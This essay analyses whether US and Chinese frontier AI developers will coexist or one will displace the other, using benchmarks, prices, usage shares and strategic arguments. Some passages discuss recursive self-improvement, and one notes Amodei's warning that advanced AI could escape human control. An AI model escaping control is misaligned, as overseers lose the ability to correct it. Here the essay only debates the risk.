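# Can the United States and China both sustain leading AI developers, or will one displace the other?

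## What the question means and who the leading developers are

A few companies in the United States and China build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, the systems behind chatbots, coding tools and software agents. Some observers expect one country's companies to pull away from the other's or drive them out of the market. Others expect both groups to stay in business for many years, though perhaps not as equals.

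The question became prominent in January 2025. On January 20, the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with American ones while apparently using a small fraction of the computing power its rivals were thought to need (DeepSeek, 2025). DeepSeek had trained it on H800 chips, which the American firm Nvidia built to reduced specifications so that it could sell them in China despite US export controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or other technology abroad). *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on January 27. It also reports that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, said people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, and that the Chinese state news agency Xinhua celebrated R1 for putting China in front. Reporters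 have compared Chinese releases to R1 ever since. *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) made the comparison when the Chinese company Zhipu reached the global top three on a major benchmark in June 2026.

Liu and Widder think "who is winning?" is the wrong question. They argue that politicians use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof of a race. That seems a fair criticism of scorekeeping. Whether both countries will still have leading developers in ten years is a narrower question, and anyone will be able to check the answer, although the cycle Liu and Widder describe will partly determine it.

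### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model performs at or near the best level in the world across a broad range of tests. A frontier developer is a company whose best general-purpose model is the world's leading model or no more than about a year behind it. The one-year cutoff is arbitrary, but without a cutoff, any company that has trained a chatbot would count.

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and computer code. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The developer then runs the finished model for customers, which engineers call inference. Each stage uses compute, the computing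 power of AI chips.

The Chinese developer MiniMax described these demands in unusually concrete terms when it launched its M4 model in December 2026. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion are active for each token (a word or part of a word). MiniMax used 20% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, training specialist models in 28 domains and then merging them. It could not get enough of any one kind of chip, so it designed M4 to run on several, including Chinese ones from Huawei and T-Head. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, was also scarce in China, so MiniMax moved most of the data that the model keeps on hand during a long task to ordinary solid-state drives and kept only the parts in active use in the fast memory. These are MiniMax's claims about a product it sells, but it had little reason to invent the shortages.

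Besides chips, developers need huge amounts of electricity for data centers, text for pre-training, many tasks whose attempts can be scored for reinforcement learning, and people with the rare skill to combine these at full scale. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes how unevenly the two countries hold these resources. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing-cluster performance and China had 15%. The United States attracts the most talented researchers, but China trains close to half of those in the top tier. Private investors put more than $109 billion into American AI in 2024, while the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025. Developers keep spending because many of them believe in scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve at a predictable rate as their size, data and compute grow.

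Compute limits sales as well as research. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026).

### Open-weight and closed models

Moonshot planned to respond to that shortage by giving away its model's weights, which most of its American rivals do not do with their best models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it, whereas a closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Publishing weights gives up some revenue, but it lets other companies run the model for users the developer could not serve. Krywko sees this as the commercial logic behind Moonshot's decision. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at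 OpenAI, which makes its money from closed models, has warned that a world of dominant open-weight models could end in "full AI communism".

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the description of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires. By that definition, they are open-weight models rather than open-source ones. People can download, use and alter such a model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch. If its developer closed down, the model would still be usable but would slowly go out of date, so the question here concerns developers more than models.

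Developers can also imitate closed models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They need access only to those outputs.

### The leading developers in December 2026

In the United States:

- Anthropic's newest model is Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found it ahead of every other publicly available closed model on December 3.
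- OpenAI has GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis examined in November in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.
- Google has Gemini 4. Its Argon version was among the models that Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lined up against Moonshot's latest in October.
- Meta has Muse Wonder, which was new when Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, made a similar comparison that month.
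- Amazon published the weights of a model named Ergo on December 1.

In China:

- Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and released its weights on November 4.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).
- DeepSeek lists V4.1-Flash-1017, from October 17, as its newest model. The general release of V4-Pro came in August.
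- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, put GLM-5.4 into its subscription service for programmers on November 23. At that point it had published neither the model's size nor any test results, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).
- MiniMax has M4, whose weights it plans to release within weeks, according to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).
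- ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, put Seed 2.1 on its cloud service on June 23, as 杨 reported in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* (2026).

The evidence for including these on the list is uneven. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo easily clear the one-year line on Raschka's measurements. The best evidence for GLM-5.4 is the standing of its predecessors, and the case for Seed 2.1 rests largely on a launch announcement that put it level with OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 in three abilities. The list is also incomplete, since Franzen mentions a strong model from the phone maker Xiaomi. But one secure frontier developer per country is enough for the question of displacement, and both countries have one today.

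### Nationality and openness are different divisions

Because the best-known Chinese models are open and the best-known American ones closed, writers often slide from one contrast to the other. All four combinations exist:

| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| American | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Ergo (Amazon) |
| Chinese | Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) |

The slide matters because many of the published measurements compare open models with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That figure approximates China's lag behind the United States reasonably well only as long as the best Chinese model is open and the best American model is closed. If Alibaba or ByteDance had a closed model better than Moonshot's open ones, the figure would make China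 look weaker than it is. If Amazon overtook Moonshot in open models, open models could catch up with closed ones even as Chinese developers lost ground. China leads in open models for now, and Raschka estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months ahead of Ergo.

A developer can also switch between publishing and withholding its weights with its next release. Mozilla's September edition notes that a major American lab had resumed publishing weights within the previous six weeks.

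### Three ways to lose a country's developers

Displacement means the lasting loss of all of one country's frontier developers. If DeepSeek went bankrupt but Moonshot carried on, China would not have been displaced. Displacement could happen to either country in three ways.

One way a country's developers could be displaced is by falling too far behind. The capability gap is the time, in months, by which one side's best model trails the other's on the same tests. Displacement of this kind would mean that a country's best model, from any company, was more than about a year behind and stayed there through several rounds of releases. A single bad year would not be enough, since a good model can follow a late one. The most feared cause is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces the next AI systems, so that whoever is ahead also moves faster. Segal raises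 this possibility for middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union, which in that scenario would never catch up, but the same reasoning could apply to the United States or China.

Another form of displacement is losing customers and funding. The engineers may be as good as ever, but sales and investment no longer cover the cost of the next model. A country has been displaced in this way if its last frontier developers stop training new frontier models for lack of money and nobody replaces them. A company might keep selling older or smaller models for years after leaving the frontier. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, treats the long-run outcome as a matter of economics more than of ability. By Willison's comparison, Moonshot charges half of what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. Prices that low could take revenue from more expensive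 developers, or they could leave Moonshot unable to fund its next model.

A government could also use force or law to displace foreign developers or its own. A chip embargo, sales ban, asset seizure or attack on data centers would count if it left a country without any frontier developer. The measures so far are much smaller. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order that keeps DeepSeek and its models out of federal civilian procurement, which affects only one company and one group of its customers. The same month China's commerce ministry proposed requiring government approval before companies share frontier models and some other technologies abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, thought the alarm over this proposal overblown because it promises automatic approval for open-source technology, but they also reported a worry that Beijing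 could later use the same framework to regulate its own AI industry.

One of these causes can lead to another. A chip embargo might make a developer fall further behind, then lose sales, and finally close in what would look like an ordinary business failure. Predicting whether the loss will last requires identifying the original cause, because a lag caused by export controls may shrink when the controls are lifted, while one caused by self-improving AI may not.

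### What coexistence and dominance would look like

Coexistence means that each country keeps at least one frontier developer for many years. The two might trade the lead every few months, or one might stay ahead indefinitely while the other follows at a steady distance. The present situation is closer to the second, with Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public American model (and further behind if American labs hold better ones in private). Someone who says that China will never catch up and someone who says that both countries will last can therefore both be right, and much of the public argument is between people in roughly this position. A three-month lag may still matter to a defense ministry, though perhaps not to a bank choosing a model for routine paperwork, and it matters more the faster the technology improves.

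Three terms from economics come up throughout the debate. In a winner-take-all market, a small advantage grows until one firm has nearly all the customers. Messaging apps tend this way because people join the one their friends already use. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. The usual example is the water supply, where a second network of pipes under the same streets would add cost but no benefit. A duopoly is a market with two dominant sellers, such as Coca-Cola and Pepsi in cola.

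All three terms describe numbers of firms, but the question here is about countries. Anthropic and OpenAI could form a duopoly that leaves no room for any Chinese developer. A dozen companies spread across both countries would be coexistence without a duopoly. Even a winner-take-all market might have one winner in each country if the two governments keep their markets separate enough.

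## The case that American developers will pull away for good

People who expect a lasting American lead mostly base their case on compute. They argue that a company with more chips can train a better model, which then helps develop its successor sooner. Through this recursive self-improvement, a rival with fewer chips falls further behind with each new model. Once the lead is wide enough, the leading country uses it to gain wealth and weapons that no other country can match, which makes the lead permanent.

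The argument is weakest in its last step, from a large lead to a permanent one. A country can be far ahead of another without being able to stop it from catching up.

### How the argument changed from 2024 to 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the most dramatic version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, could supply billions of automated scientists and engineers and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in AI would then become a lead of decades in weapons. He cited the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. A coalition with what he took to be a 20- to 30-year technological lead beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than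 3,000. He thought superintelligence could overcome even nuclear deterrence by finding hidden submarines, infiltrating missile sites with tiny drones and mass-producing interceptors. He also thought a lead of a few months might be enough if AI research sped up abruptly.

Aschenbrenner urged Americans to secure this lead, but he thought they could easily fail. He expected China to build power plants and data centers faster than the United States, and to steal American algorithms, or the finished models, from laboratories with poor security.

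Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more careful case in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he had to explain why a cheap Chinese model did not undermine an argument that depended on expensive chips. He illustrated scaling with made-up numbers, in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. An idea that doubles efficiency lets a developer reach 40% for $5 million. But Amodei argued that smarter models are so valuable that developers spend as much as before, or more, to train even better ones. He regarded DeepSeek's low costs as roughly in line with the usual yearly decline, and he expected American companies to apply the same techniques with more chips. On this view, if an efficiency gain spreads to both countries, the one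 with more compute stays ahead.

He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, the world would be bipolar, with powerful AI on both sides. He did not expect that balance to last, because China could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base. If China could not get them, the world would be unipolar, at least for a while. Since AI can help build smarter AI, a temporary lead might be "parlayed into a durable advantage". He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the chips.

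The hedges in that passage are important. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk soon afterward, Amodei granted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years. He called that delay "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest. The argument therefore needs something irreversible to happen before China catches up. If powerful AI arrives on schedule, but China develops its own a year or two later and catches up in chips in the 2030s, the United States will have had only a temporary lead. 2026 is now nearly over, and the world looks more bipolar than unipolar, since Moonshot is only about three months behind.

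In May 2026, Anthropic turned the argument into policy recommendations for the US government. Its paper *2028* (2026) estimates the American lead at several months or more and argues that, if the United States and its allies act now, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". It then describes two scenarios for the year 2028.

In the first version, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. Every leading laboratory is American. When one of them makes a big advance, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and Chinese companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. The American lead also reinforces itself by attracting allies, who enlarge the market for American AI. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster than the United States does. Chinese hackers remain a serious threat, and Huawei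 and Alibaba data centers spread through poorer countries, running cheaper models on older chips.

A lasting gap of 12 to 24 months would put every Chinese company past the one-year line, so the first scenario amounts to displacement. The second is coexistence, although Anthropic presents it as a danger. Neither covers the wide range of outcomes in between, such as China being nine months behind.

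The first scenario depends on three policies:

- closing the loopholes through which Chinese laboratories smuggle American chips, rent them in foreign data centers and buy chipmaking equipment
- punishing and preventing distillation
- promoting American AI abroad

Anthropic's forecast that the United States will pull away is therefore conditional on a change in government policy. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that by July the company was warning that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap.

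Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests "a finish line, after which one side will conclusively secure victory", and prefers "an ongoing contest for advantage". This is a much weaker claim than permanent victory, and it is somewhat at odds with the same paper's claim that an advantage in compute compounds into "a durable lead in AI itself". If the government must keep defending the lead with new controls, a later government could lose it.

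### Decisive strategic advantage

A lead can become permanent only if something ends the contest. An advantage that would do so is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for technological and other advantages great enough to allow "complete world domination". Displacement requires less than world domination, since a lead would be decisive if it let its holder prevent any rival from catching up.

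Mateusz, writing for the group Convergence Analysis on the forum LessWrong, says advocates of an AI race tend to mix up the claim that some possible AI system could give a superpower a decisive advantage with the claim that the United States could build such a system soon, under present conditions. The first claim could easily be true even if the second is false, and Mateusz doubts the second. Recursive self-improvement is supposed to connect them, but nobody knows what conditions it requires or where it stops.

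### From a better model to the power to stop a rival

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, thinks the argument has an "incomplete link chain". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, was responding to Amodei's more recent warning that a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily, but his questions apply equally to an American lead. He first asks what the lead is in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI working in more factories, hospitals and vehicles. A country gains power over another through a specific gap, such as the ability to break into weapons systems whose owner cannot detect the attack or recover from it, and a better benchmark score does not show that such a gap exists. AI-driven drones also still require minerals, factories, trained engineers and supply lines.

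Anthropic partly concedes this point, ranking model intelligence first among four fronts of competition but warning that China could make up for a deficit there by adopting AI faster and selling it more widely. If so, the United States could do the same if its models fell behind.

Anthropic and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding disagree about how quickly a better model becomes military power. Anthropic thinks a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding replies that general-purpose technologies have never spread that quickly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and it did so mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. An army would have to reorganize far more than a small software team would, and Ding notes that even a team of three engineers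 at OpenAI had to reorganize its work when it built a product entirely with AI-written code. For a time, the team spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop".

Ding's history is good evidence about anything that depends on factories or retrained soldiers, but weaker evidence about hacking, where a new model can be useful almost at once. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. But this example shows that defenders benefit too, and Ding doubts that attackers will gain more.

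Ding's complaint that Anthropic keeps postponing its deadline seems less fair. Amodei's essay gave 2026–2027 and the May paper is about 2028, but the paper says transformative AI will already have arrived by then, which is compatible with the earlier dates. The faster AI improves, the weaker the evidence from slow adoption in the past, and Ding gives little space to the possibility of rapid improvement.

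Mateusz argues that even if the United States turned better models into much greater military power, this might not be enough, since it failed to impose its preferred governments in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite overwhelming superiority. These cases are less relevant than they look, because stopping a rival's AI program would require wrecking data centers and chip factories, not running the country afterward. The Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner cites, shows how one-sided that kind of destruction can be.

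Mateusz's nuclear example is a closer parallel. In the 1950s the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons and could see it catching up, yet it did not strike first. China already has nuclear weapons, so an attack would risk retaliation unless superintelligence had first found and disabled them. Aschenbrenner believes it could. His evidence is a list of things that better sensors and drones might do, which makes the idea conceivable but is little help in predicting whether a president would risk losing a city by relying on it.

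Sabotage would be quieter. The standard example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program. Mateusz points out that it took several years to prepare, against a country with far fewer technical experts than China. Much of that work was intelligence gathering, which is harder to automate than writing code. The country that is behind could also use sabotage to hold back the leader. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have described a standoff, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance.

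China would probably act while the American lead was still growing. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that, if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level general AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. Its reason to act early would grow stronger as the lead came to look larger and more permanent. A war over Taiwan would endanger the factories that make most of the chips American developers use, so an attempt to displace China's developers could cripple developers in both countries.

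Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei warns that advanced AI could escape human control, but his argument about China assumes that the same systems will obey whichever government has them. A country that cannot control its AI does not have a decisive advantage.

Those who want the lead also intend to give up part of it for safety, which is a sensible use. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead might spend six months of its lead making its own systems safe, and his September 2026 proposal to slow American development would limit the slowdown to the size of the lead.

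Export control is the one method of stopping China that the United States is using. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Controls do not require superintelligence or the risk of nuclear war. But by Amodei's own estimate of Chinese chipmaking, they give the United States perhaps 10 to 15 years.

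### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant by growing faster, without attacking anyone. The research group Forethought examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) and calls its conclusions tentative.

Economies have historically grown at a roughly exponential rate. If two of them grow at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. Forethought thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in its model can automate both mental and physical work, could break this pattern. A country could invest its output in more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to invest. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. Forethought represents this with the equation

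Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is proportional to the size of the economy. Take two countries, one of which starts out twice as large. By the time the larger has doubled its output, it is three times the size of the smaller. By the time it has grown tenfold, it is eleven times the size. (The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe the period before growth runs into physical limits.)

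Under the same equation, both countries follow the same curve, so the smaller one reaches each level of output a fixed number of years after the larger, even as the difference in their output grows faster and faster. If AI progress worked this way, a three-month capability gap could stay at three months and still matter more and more, which is roughly why Aschenbrenner thought a few months might be decisive. A head start alone would not lengthen the gap to the 12 or 24 months in Anthropic's first scenario. The leader would also have to keep some other advantage, such as more chips.

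Forethought considers several objections to its simple model. One is that countries trade, so the relevant unit is a trading bloc rather than a country. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the other countries would outgrow it if they all traded together. The leader needs more than half of world output to avoid this. Forethought thinks AI could raise the American share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise during the industrial revolution, and notes that the United States and its allies already produce more than half. Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs, least of all chips. Cutting off trade would perhaps reduce everyone's output to a third of its current level, but a country that expected its economy to double every year might accept that.

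The objection that Forethought finds fairly convincing is that followers can copy technologies the leader has to discover. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early reasoning model, made similar systems much easier to build, even without access to the model. American companies would also compete to sell their AI abroad, where it might instruct workers in German factories to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies on a huge scale. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing chip controls.

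This supports the case for American dominance less than it might seem to. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, as Forethought acknowledges. Its scenario is also more plausible if the leader has already prevented other countries from developing near-frontier AI, so using it to explain displacement is partly circular. Forethought does describe one way a temporary lead could become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, and a country that seized most of the rest while it was ahead could keep its advantage even after others caught up technologically. The idea is coherent, but it has little bearing on whether Moonshot survives the next decade.

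### Anthropic's stake in the argument

Anthropic sells closed models, and the policies it recommends would weaken its Chinese competitors and help it find customers abroad. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company was winning the race Amodei described and preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in November. A center at Fudan University in Shanghai finds that Amodei's policy proposals overlap closely with Anthropic's commercial interests. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) is blunter, but it comes from state media in the country the controls target. Ding, who has no such stake, was surprised that the May paper provoked so little debate. He suspects that many of the people best qualified to criticize it work for Anthropic or hope to.

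The paper does not answer this charge, but Anthropic has addressed it elsewhere. Anthropic wrote in a February 2026 statement that it had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to refuse service to majority Chinese-owned companies worldwide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims more broadly that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

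Those costs are some evidence that the company believes what it says. But they are small compared with what it would gain from a world without Chinese competitors, so self-interest may still play a part. The motive hardly matters for the arguments about scaling, deterrence and trade, because anyone can examine the reasoning. It matters more for claims that rest on what happens inside the laboratories. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. The case for a permanent lead depends heavily on that claim, and the companies that make it hold most of the evidence.

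## The case that Chinese developers will displace American ones

People who expect Chinese developers to displace American ones make two arguments. The first is that if Chinese models are good enough for most work and cost far less, American companies will lose the customers whose payments fund their research, even if American models remain better. The second is that China will build the best models because it has more engineers and electricity and builds faster. There is much more evidence for the argument about price, but so far it shows Chinese models taking over a huge volume of cheap work while American companies keep most of the money.

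### Good enough and much cheaper

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* made this case in July 2026, the week Moonshot released Kimi K3, on the grounds that most corporate AI work, such as routine coding, summaries and customer service, does not need the smartest model. One AI investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, leaving perhaps 5% for OpenAI or Anthropic. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compared using a frontier model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" and said that a cheaper model could cost up to 50 times less. Krikorian is not neutral, since Mozilla has promoted open software for decades, but the point about routine work is hard to dispute.

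Customers can also switch models quickly. *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* points out that a programmer who uses a model through an API, a connection between two pieces of software, can swap in another model and keep the same prompts. The essay also argues that publishing weights helps Chinese developers get around their shortage of chips and turns the product American companies sell into a cheap commodity.

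The business scholar Clayton Christensen described this pattern, now usually called low-end disruption, using American steel as one example. Small mills that melted scrap started with reinforcing bars, the cheapest and least demanding product. The big mills gave up that business readily because it earned them little. The small mills then improved their steel and moved on to beams and later to sheet, and each time the big mills retreated to something more profitable. Each retreat made sense on its own, but eventually the big mills had few products left to retreat to. In AI, summarizing emails would correspond to reinforcing bars, and difficult programming and scientific research to sheet steel.

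The analogy works only if the cheap product improves faster than buyers' needs grow. A builder needs steel of a certain strength and gains nothing by paying for stronger steel, but a company that gets a better model may find harder work for it to do. Much of the disagreement about Chinese competition is over whether most AI buyers are like the builder or will keep finding uses for better models.

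### What the same job costs

Suppose a company translates an archive of a million tokens, or about 1,500 pages, and the translation is as long as the original. Willison gives Kimi K3.1 Pro's list price as $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, so the job would cost $12. It would cost the same with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $24 with Claude Opus 5.5. 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) does the same calculation for DeepSeek's small, fast model, whose price doubles at busy times of day.

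| Model | Developer | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | American, closed | $24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | American, closed | $12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Chinese, open-weight | $12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | Chinese, open-weight | $0.75 off-peak, $1.50 at peak |

DeepSeek's model costs 1/32 to 1/16 as much as Claude. Kimi, which is much closer to Claude in ability, costs half as much as Claude and at least as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. The largest savings therefore come from weaker Chinese models, and a company that wants a Chinese model near the frontier saves far less.

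List prices can also mislead, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same job. Many write out long reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for it. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Kimi produced 150 million output tokens on the firm's main set of tests, compared with 87 million for the median model in its class. If Claude could do a job with half as many tokens as Kimi, the two would cost the same. Software agents complicate the comparison further, because they repeatedly send the same files to the model, and a provider that caches those files charges much less for them. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) found that a fresh input token costs almost eight times as much as a cached one, so good caching can reduce the bill more than a lower list price.

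### Who uses Chinese models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best evidence that foreign customers will pay a Chinese developer. Moonshot told investors that its annualized revenue (current sales projected over a full year) had passed $1 billion by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by 虎嗅网. In June, before K3 came out, the figure was $300 million. Moonshot had said early in the year that it earned far more abroad than in China. The company was preparing to go public and had a strong incentive to present its growth favorably, but the reported increase, more than threefold in about two months, is large even allowing for that.

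Most of the public evidence on usage comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one connection. Chinese models already held its top five places when K3 was released. They accounted for about 58% of the tokens American companies used on the platform in July 2026, after a brief peak of 63%, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. Their share was under 10% in early 2025.

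The shift continued after July. Open-weight models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of November 23, up from 31% a year earlier. Seven of the ten largest open-weight developers are Chinese, and they accounted for 87% of open-weight tokens over the platform's last eight weeks of data, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). Multiplying the two percentages gives Chinese developers roughly two-thirds of all tokens on the platform.

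Other counts make the lead look larger. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) shows Chinese models ahead by 111 trillion tokens to 19 trillion in one November week, but it includes only the nine most popular models. Those nine accounted for 130 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens that week.

Closed models, however, still take nearly three-quarters of spending on the same platform, and the companies competing for first place are American. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that daily spending on Google's models passed spending on Anthropic's on November 30, for the first time in 2026. DeepSeek has 46% of open-weight tokens but 31% of open-weight spending, which is perhaps 8% of total spending.

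American sales on OpenRouter have also been growing. Total spending grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November, and closed models took nearly three-quarters of the larger total. Even if they had taken every dollar in January, their sales must have grown at least about sixfold, although they lost most of the traffic. One warning sign for them is that spending has grown more slowly than usage since early October, and OpenRouter suggests that customers have begun to manage their costs more urgently.

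The average price of a token on the platform fell by 84% over the same months, but a Chinese price war may not be the main cause. According to OpenRouter's breakdown, reported by 凤凰网科技, better use of caching accounts for 33% of the fall, customers switching to cheaper open-weight models for 28%, and new models with lower launch prices for only about 3%.

Tokens are a poor measure of how much useful work a model does. In October the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as one from a person, and almost all of them were input. If an agent rereads the same files a hundred times, every reading is counted. Free use is counted too, and the free version of an Nvidia model ranks ninth in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December. Comparing two models of similar ability in the same table is more informative. Customers put 9.8 trillion tokens through Claude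 Opus 5.5 that week and 5 trillion through Kimi K3.1 Pro, although Claude's list price is twice as high.

The largest omission from OpenRouter's figures is direct sales to companies, such as a bank that buys Claude under a contract with Anthropic or through its cloud provider. The figures also exclude anyone using a developer's own app or API. They undercount Chinese models too, because they leave out companies that run DeepSeek on their own machines. But the missing contracts probably matter more for revenue, which funds the next model.

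Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, analyzed its complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. For many comparisons, they also excluded models more than a year old because outdated software keeps downloading them automatically. In the last year of the data, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of new models and American developers had 15.8%. Over the whole period, the American share was 27.5% and the Chinese share was 6.3%.

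That is a big change, though neither country is close to a majority. Unaffiliated individuals and international online groups together had more than half of the recent downloads. Many of them distribute adapted versions of other developers' models, so national shares depend on whether a download is credited to whoever adapted the model or whoever trained the original.

Counts of these adapted versions, or derivatives, favor China more strongly. besthub.dev's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* says that developers have built more than 200,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, and it cites Stanford's AI institute for the finding that 63% of new fine-tuned models in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. besthub.dev is a weak source, and its figure of over a billion Qwen downloads by January 2026 is hard to compare with the 2.2 billion that Longpre and colleagues counted for all of Hugging Face over five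 years, because they removed repeat downloads.

Download counts on Hugging Face are good evidence of which open models programmers like to build on. They cannot show whether customers are leaving OpenAI or Anthropic, because those companies' best models are not available to download there. They also do not measure how much a model is used, since a student who tries it once and a bank that runs it all day each add one download.

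### Whether cheap traffic can starve American research

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has helped build open models, thinks people who rely on coding agents will keep paying for the best one because a better agent visibly gets more done. He would pay $2,000 a month himself. One enthusiast's willingness to pay is weak evidence, but OpenRouter's spending figures are consistent with his view.

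Lambert also accepts much of the low-end argument. He expects many businesses to find a model good enough for a particular task and never replace it, and he thinks open models will eventually create more total value than OpenAI and Anthropic. But many companies will share that value, and competition among them will keep margins thin. American developers would then lose most of the market by volume but still be very profitable.

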